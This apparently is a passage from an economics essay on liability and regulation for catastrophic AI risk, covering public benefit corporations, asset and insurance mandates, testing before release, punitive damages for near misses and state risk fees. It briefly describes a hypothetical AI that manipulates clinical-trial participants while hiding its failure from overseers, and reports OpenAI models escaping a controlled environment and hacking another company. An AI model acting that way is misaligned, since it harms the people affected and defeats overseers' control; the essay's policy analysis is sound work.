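It is hard to tell from share prices whether investors are relying on limited liability. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its prospectus had 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Investors still paid more than the price range Anthropic had first proposed. They may have been relying on limited liability, or they may have thought a catastrophe unlikely. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the document has little about risks to everyone else, but a prospectus is meant to tell buyers what they could lose.

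### Whether a company's legal form changes the incentive

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a non-profit foundation that appoints its board.

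Becoming a public benefit corporation does not remove a company's limited liability or give victims any more money. It protects directors who spend on safety at the expense of profit, but does not require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to properly balance shareholders' interests with those of others, so people whom an accident might harm cannot sue on those grounds.

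The form could still matter if it changed what the people in charge care about. Suppose directors give some weight, w, to the harm that the company could not pay for. Instead of minimising x + p(x)A, as an ordinary company would, they minimise:

x + p(x)[A + w(H − A)]

At the hazardous plant, the company has $1 billion and an accident would do $1 trillion of harm. If its directors give no weight to the harm the company couldn't pay for, the risk is 0.5 per cent a year. If they give that harm a weight of 10 per cent, they would act as if they had about $101 billion to lose, and the risk would fall to about 0.005 per cent, which is still ten times the best level. Unlike a fixed sum of capital, concern for victims becomes a stronger incentive as the possible harm grows.

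Outsiders cannot easily check how much weight a company's directors really give to the public's interests, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. According to press reports quoted by Tsai, Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of shareholders' votes, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so they gain nothing if a gamble succeeds. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and founders and employees both own shares.

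OpenAI's history shows how weak such control can be. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the employees could have taken much of the company's value with them.

Even directors who care about the public may decide that everyone will be safer if their company stays ahead of less careful ones. A public purpose can then become a reason to move faster. Companies can also give up benefit corporation status, as xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, did in 2024.

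## Which instruments work when firms cannot pay

A company can give up its public purpose, and outsiders cannot easily check how seriously its directors take it. Governments have firmer instruments, such as requiring a company to hold assets, buy insurance or pay for the risk it creates, or refusing to let it operate until it shows its product is safe. These apply before an accident, while the company still has money. Under proportional shareholder liability, victims would have to collect from thousands of investors afterwards. Some of the government instruments make companies more careful, while others mainly determine which companies can operate.

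### Requiring firms to hold assets

The simplest rule bars anyone with less than a minimum amount of assets from taking up a dangerous activity. Shavell analysed this rule in 2005 for people who cannot increase their assets. It keeps out the poorest, who would take the least care and be most willing to take part when they should not. When Texas made oil producers post bonds, many of the smallest left the industry. The minimum does not change how much care the remaining participants take, because they would have had just as much to lose without it.

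A minimum asset requirement also shuts out some people whose activity is worth its risks. In Shavell's model, a minimum is worth setting only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The minimum should also be lower than the harm. If an accident would do $1 million of harm, someone with $990,000 has almost the right incentives, so excluding everyone in that position would block many good decisions and very few bad ones.

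Companies can often raise more money, which makes a higher minimum for assets more attractive. The hazardous plant in the earlier examples could do $10 billion of harm, and its owner had $1 billion in assets. If the law required $5 billion and the owner raised it, the company would spend $15.0 million on care instead of $6.9 million, and the yearly risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. To keep the money in the company, the law would also have to stop the owner from paying it out as dividends or borrowing against it.

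Shavell would not impose such requirements where the only victims are a firm's own customers. Customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer.

### When care limits the damage

Shavell assumed that care makes accidents less likely, whereas Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that care reduces the harm accidents cause but not their likelihood. People then take either the best care or none, depending on whether their assets exceed a threshold that Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest had already found for precautions of this kind.

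Only a company with at least $25 billion in assets would put up the containment building described earlier. A regulator might mistakenly think $5 billion in assets was enough, because an accident at a plant with the building could do no more than $5 billion of harm.

Kim and Koh therefore find that the minimum may have to exceed the harm that a careful firm would do. It can even be best to ban everyone who would be careless. That is never best in Shavell's model, where people who can pay for nearly all the harm are nearly as careful as they should be, but here a company with $24 billion is as careless as one with nothing. A plant without the building does $50 million of expected harm a year (a 0.1 per cent chance of $50 billion), so banning all careless companies is best if those with just under $25 billion that chose to operate would earn less than $50 million a year on average.

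Kim and Koh also find that people should be free to meet the requirement partly with insurance, as long as the total is at least as high as before. Some of the benefit depends on an unusual assumption that the insurer pays a fixed sum after any accident and the customer keeps whatever the victims are not owed. This rewards the customer for limiting the damage. Ordinary liability insurance pays only what victims are owed, so the insurer would have to check that the containment building existed and charge less if it did. A building is easy to check, but most other precautions are harder.

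### Compulsory insurance

A company that could not pay for an accident may still be able to pay an insurance premium. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which discourages people from taking up the activity when they would gain little from it.

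If the insurer can observe care, insurance also makes people more careful. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would then save an insured person $500 on the premium, but would reduce an uninsured person's own expected loss by only $100. Shavell shows that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement under these conditions.

The ranking can reverse if the insurer cannot observe care. Careful and careless customers then pay the same premium, which leaves them with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at stake in an accident that would bankrupt them anyway. At the hazardous plant, full insurance of this kind would have much the same effect as the fully liable lender described earlier. The company would take slightly less care, and the premium of about $47 million a year would force it to close even a plant that was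 worth running with proper care.

Such insurance can still be useful when the main problem is that too many people take part. Shavell imagines an activity with a 10 per cent chance of doing harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. An asset requirement of 50 keeps out the people who would gain 5, because anyone with 50 to lose has an expected loss of at least 5. It also keeps out people who would gain 15 but own less than 50. A requirement to buy full insurance, which costs 10, deters everyone who would gain 5 and admits anyone who would gain 15 and can afford the premium.

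Individuals may be unable to afford the premium to insure a worthwhile activity, but a company with a profitable project can borrow to pay it. Shavell therefore concludes that companies should have to insure against all the harm they might do to outsiders, provided insurers can observe how careful the companies are. This assumes that somebody will sell the insurance. Trout estimated that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of accident cover.

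### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Insurers do some of a regulator's work if they can observe how careful firms are and charge careless ones more. Trout thinks this is most useful where firms cannot pay for the harm they might do, competition pushes them to cut corners, or managers misjudge rare dangers. How much insurers achieve depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Trout expects the best results for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers do little to discipline companies for them.

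An insurer also has to gain from making its customers safer. It gains little if it has only a small sum at risk, if customers soon leave for another insurer, or if rivals can win business by asking fewer questions. Trout therefore suggests a mandate that covers catastrophes instead of everyday losses and encourages either a specialised insurer or a mutual owned jointly by the developers. A captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, would not qualify, because that company would still be carrying its own risk.

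Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, draw a more pessimistic lesson from insurance against hacking. Companies have bought this insurance for more than two decades, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it has done little to make them more secure. Insurers have relied heavily on questionnaires and had poor evidence about which precautions work, partly because attackers keep changing their methods. After a break-in, the company's lawyers often run the investigation and keep its findings confidential in case of a lawsuit, so the insurer may not learn what went wrong.

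Insurance against hacking meets few of Trout's conditions. Many insurers compete to sell it to a very large number of companies, and most policies last a year. American nuclear insurers, who formed a single pool and inspected the same few sites for decades, came much closer to meeting them. AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but their technology changes quickly, as hacking does. The AI insurance on sale in 2026, which covers at most about $50 million, also looks more like insurance against hacking. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is therefore a good guide to what the market will do by itself, but a weaker one to what a single compulsory mutual insurer could do, especially if the law made developers share their incident reports with it.

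The amount of cover limits how far even a well-informed insurer can reduce the risk. Suppose the hazardous plant could do $1 trillion of harm, and the law required the company to hold $20 billion in assets and insurance combined. If the insurer could observe the company's care, the company would spend $21.9 million on it, and the yearly risk would be 0.025 per cent. That is a twentieth of the risk without the requirement, but still fifty times the best level.

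A requirement this large might also keep small developers out of the market. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) accepts that liability would create barriers to entry, but replies that AI will produce natural monopolies anyway. This reply is weak, because a tendency towards monopoly is a reason to protect the remaining competitors. A better reply is that the requirement could depend on what a model can do, so that a small company with a harmless model would need no cover. The requirement should stop a small company whose model could do $20 billion of harm, unless the company can find an insurer.

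### Testing before release

An insurer must price the danger, which is difficult when nobody knows how large it is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do in that situation if developers are also more optimistic than everyone else.

In their model, one developer has designed an algorithm and can sell it in two periods. In the first period, it can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but also does more harm. In the second period, the developer either releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the test to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider release.

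Each sale may harm the whole population, as when a tool for fraud makes everyone less safe. The developer bears either none of this harm or only as much as a single household does. In an illustrative example, 1,000 households would each pay $100 for the algorithm. There is a 10 per cent chance that every copy sold does $2 of harm to each household, or $2,000 in total, and otherwise the algorithm is harmless. The expected harm is $200 a copy, which is more than the $100 a buyer would pay, so nobody should sell it. A developer that bears the same harm as one household expects to lose only 20 cents a copy, so without regulation it sells to everyone.

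A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works like strict liability. It would stop a developer from selling if the developer could pay and saw the risk as society does. But a developer that thought the chance of harm was 1 per cent would expect to pay only $20 a copy and would go on selling.

The regulator could instead tax developers based on its own estimate of the expected harm. But an optimistic developer would still test on too many people in the first period, because it overestimates the chance that a test will lead to a profitable release. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax for what the developer really believes. Optimistic developers would pay more, so all developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

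Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator does not need to know what developers believe if it can limit the number of users in a test. The regulator sets the best test size, then uses the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. Every developer would prefer a larger test, so they all test on exactly the permitted number of users.

The model then adds limited liability: a developer cannot pay more tax in either period than it earned from sales in that period. For simplicity, the model also assumes that the developer and society agree about the risk. A tax on actual harm then fails in both periods. In the example, the developer would owe $2,000 for a harmful copy but could pay only the $100 it had earned, so its expected tax would be $10 a copy and it would sell.

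A tax on expected harm works in the second period even though the developer cannot pay it in full. The regulator charges $200 a copy and can collect only $100, but that is all the revenue, so the developer gains nothing by selling. In the first period, however, testing also produces valuable information. Each test user costs society $100.20 ($200.20 of expected harm, including the developer's own 20 cents, minus the $100 the user gains), but the developer loses only its own 20 cents, so it tests on too many people.

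Testing and approval do not depend on the developer's ability to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues state that this approach still works under limited liability, but they do not prove it separately.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same paper, that requiring approval was not enough. In that version, the developer also chose how novel to make the algorithm, and more novel algorithms had more uncertain effects. The developer chose too much novelty even when it needed approval. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome despite limited liability, as long as the test was short relative to the time the algorithm would be in use. The 2026 version leaves out the choice of novelty and adds disagreement about the risk.

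The two results are compatible. Approval controls what a company releases, but it gives the company too little reason to design something safer. A regulator that wanted to influence both decisions would need to combine approval with some liability or another charge.

Testing also works only if the company can reverse a release. If it cannot, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, Guerreiro and colleagues' policy becomes a choice between allowing and forbidding the release based on the evidence available beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a small test does little harm. That may be wrong for AI systems that can act on their own, since OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment in 2026 and hacked another company.

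How well regulation works also depends on the regulator's judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so their model cannot show what happens when a regulator is too cautious or too relaxed. They accept that liability may work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. They also warn that large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves.

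### Charging more for harm that courts can reach

Courts can make companies pay for ordinary accidents, even if not for catastrophes. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products that share control with a human user, such as self-driving cars. These products may cause ordinary accidents, and the AI adds a risk of harm too large for full liability to be practical.

In the 2026 *Economic Journal* version of their paper, Chen and Hua find that charging a company more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can make society better off, even if the company also does less research. The higher charge discourages the company from giving the AI too much autonomy. If research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the best outcome.

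Higher damages for ordinary accidents do not encourage research that reduces only the extreme risk. For example, a car maker might be able to protect its cars against a single hack that would make them all crash at once. This protection would not prevent ordinary crashes, so higher damages for those crashes would not reward it. Chen and Hua find that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better than liability in such cases.

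Weil would apply the higher charge only to near misses. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he imagines an AI system running a clinical trial and unable to recruit enough people honestly. Instead of telling its overseers, it manipulates people into taking a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects. A court could order compensation for those people. If it looked as though the system could easily have caused a catastrophe, Weil would also make the responsible company pay punitive damages for that risk.

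Suppose a system has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million a year. To charge the developer for it through near misses, which happen on average once in a hundred years, a court would add punitive damages of:

(0.00001 × $1 trillion) ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

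The developer would pay $1.1 billion after a near miss, so its expected bill would be $11 million a year, equal to the expected harm from both kinds of accident. A developer with $2 billion could pay the $1.1 billion but not the cost of the catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costing $3 million a year would halve both risks. It would be worth about $0.5 million a year to the developer without the punitive damages and about $5.5 million with them, so the developer would take it only with the damages.

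In this example, near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes. If they were only ten times as common, the punitive damages would be $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. Like Chen and Hua's higher charge, the damages do not reward a precaution that prevents only catastrophes, unless the court reduces the damages for companies that have taken it.

The main objection to these punitive damages is that a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the estimate were ten times too high, the punitive damages would be too. A defender can reply that ordinary damages leave out the catastrophe entirely, so even a rough estimate is an improvement. This reply is persuasive if courts' mistakes are moderate, but less so if juries differ so widely that developers cannot predict what they would owe.

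American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages are seldom constitutional when they reach ten times the compensation, as they do in this example. Legislators could change the conduct requirement but not the constitutional limit. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would need strict duties to report them.

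### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman's plan would make other frontier developers pay whatever damages a bankrupt developer could not, much as American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident. Suppose six developers each have $200 billion, and one causes $1 trillion of harm. That developer would lose its $200 billion, and the other five would owe $160 billion each.

A precaution that halved one developer's risk would be worth $100 million a year to that developer, with or without the plan. Under the plan, it would also be worth $80 million a year to each of the other five. Together the six would gain $500 million a year, equal to the reduction in expected harm.

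The developer taking the precaution still gains only $100 million, so the plan improves safety only if the other developers can persuade or force it to act. They could inspect one another's work, share safety research, or pay for some of the precautions. Each would be tempted to leave this to the others, but with so few developers that problem may be manageable. The plan would also weaken the race between them, because a developer that pushed a rival into neglecting safety might have to pay for the resulting harm.

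Companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices. Competition authorities could allow agreements on testing and incidents, forbid agreements on prices, and send an official to the meetings. That would deal with the obvious cases, but an agreement to delay a new model is harder to judge because it could both make people safer and protect the companies' profits.

The large developers would also have a reason to exclude small ones, because small developers would add risk to the group but little money. The large developers might press for safety standards that only they could afford. The government could prevent this by deciding who must join and basing each company's share on the danger of its models, but it would then need to measure that danger.

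One disaster could bankrupt several companies. OpenAI and xAI might well be unable to raise $160 billion. Capping each company's contribution would prevent a chain of failures, but victims or taxpayers would have to bear the remaining losses.

### The state as paid insurer of last resort

Governments often end up paying for losses that are too large for an industry to cover, usually without having charged for the protection. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would cover catastrophic harm from AI, and each developer would have to pay a fee in advance based on the risk it created.

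The company pays the fee before any accident, so it does not need enough money to pay for the accident itself. In the earlier example, a plant whose owner has $1 billion could do $1 trillion of harm. A fair fee for the harm that the company could not pay for would be about $5 billion a year if it spent $6.9 million on care, and about $5 million a year if it spent $41.5 million, so it would spend the $41.5 million. If the catastrophe left nobody to compensate, the fee would be a tax on danger and would have the same effect.

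The table compares this fee with other rules applied to the same plant. The last column shows the minimum the plant would have to earn each year, before the costs of care and accidents, for the company to run it.

| Rule | Spending on care | Yearly risk | Earnings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $6.9 million | 0.5% | $11.9 million |
| Flat state fee of $5 million | $6.9 million | 0.5% | $16.9 million |
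| $20 billion of assets and insurance, with care observed | $21.9 million | 0.025% | $26.9 million |
| State fee based on a tenth of the true risk | $30.0 million | 0.005% | $35.0 million |
| Permit that requires the best care | $41.5 million | 0.0005% | $41.5 million |
| Accurate state fee | $41.5 million | 0.0005% | $46.5 million |

Only the accurate fee leads to the right decision about both care and activity. The permit produces the same care, but the company does not pay for the remaining $5 million of expected harm, so it would run some plants that are not worth their risk. The permit also requires the government to know which precautions are best. A fee lets the company choose its own precautions, but the government has to know how much risk remains.

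Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian truth serum, a method in which people give their own view and predict what others will say. The survey would reward people whose view is more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, people do best by answering honestly.

Honest experts can still be wrong, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Developers' staff could also collude to give low estimates. But an inexact fee can still be useful. In the table, a fee based on a tenth of the true risk cuts the risk to a hundredth of its level under liability alone.

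Politics may be a greater problem than measurement. The American government charged nuclear operators a fee that did not depend on how safely they ran their plants, and it charges insurers nothing in advance for its terrorism backstop. AI developers would probably press for a flat fee, which is predictable and does not mark any company as dangerous. Trout's plan to spend the fees on safety research, with public money added to the projects that developers chose to support, might reduce their resistance. A flat fee would not change how much care a company takes. If the government also let shareholders keep their shares after a disaster, the company would take less care than with no scheme at all.
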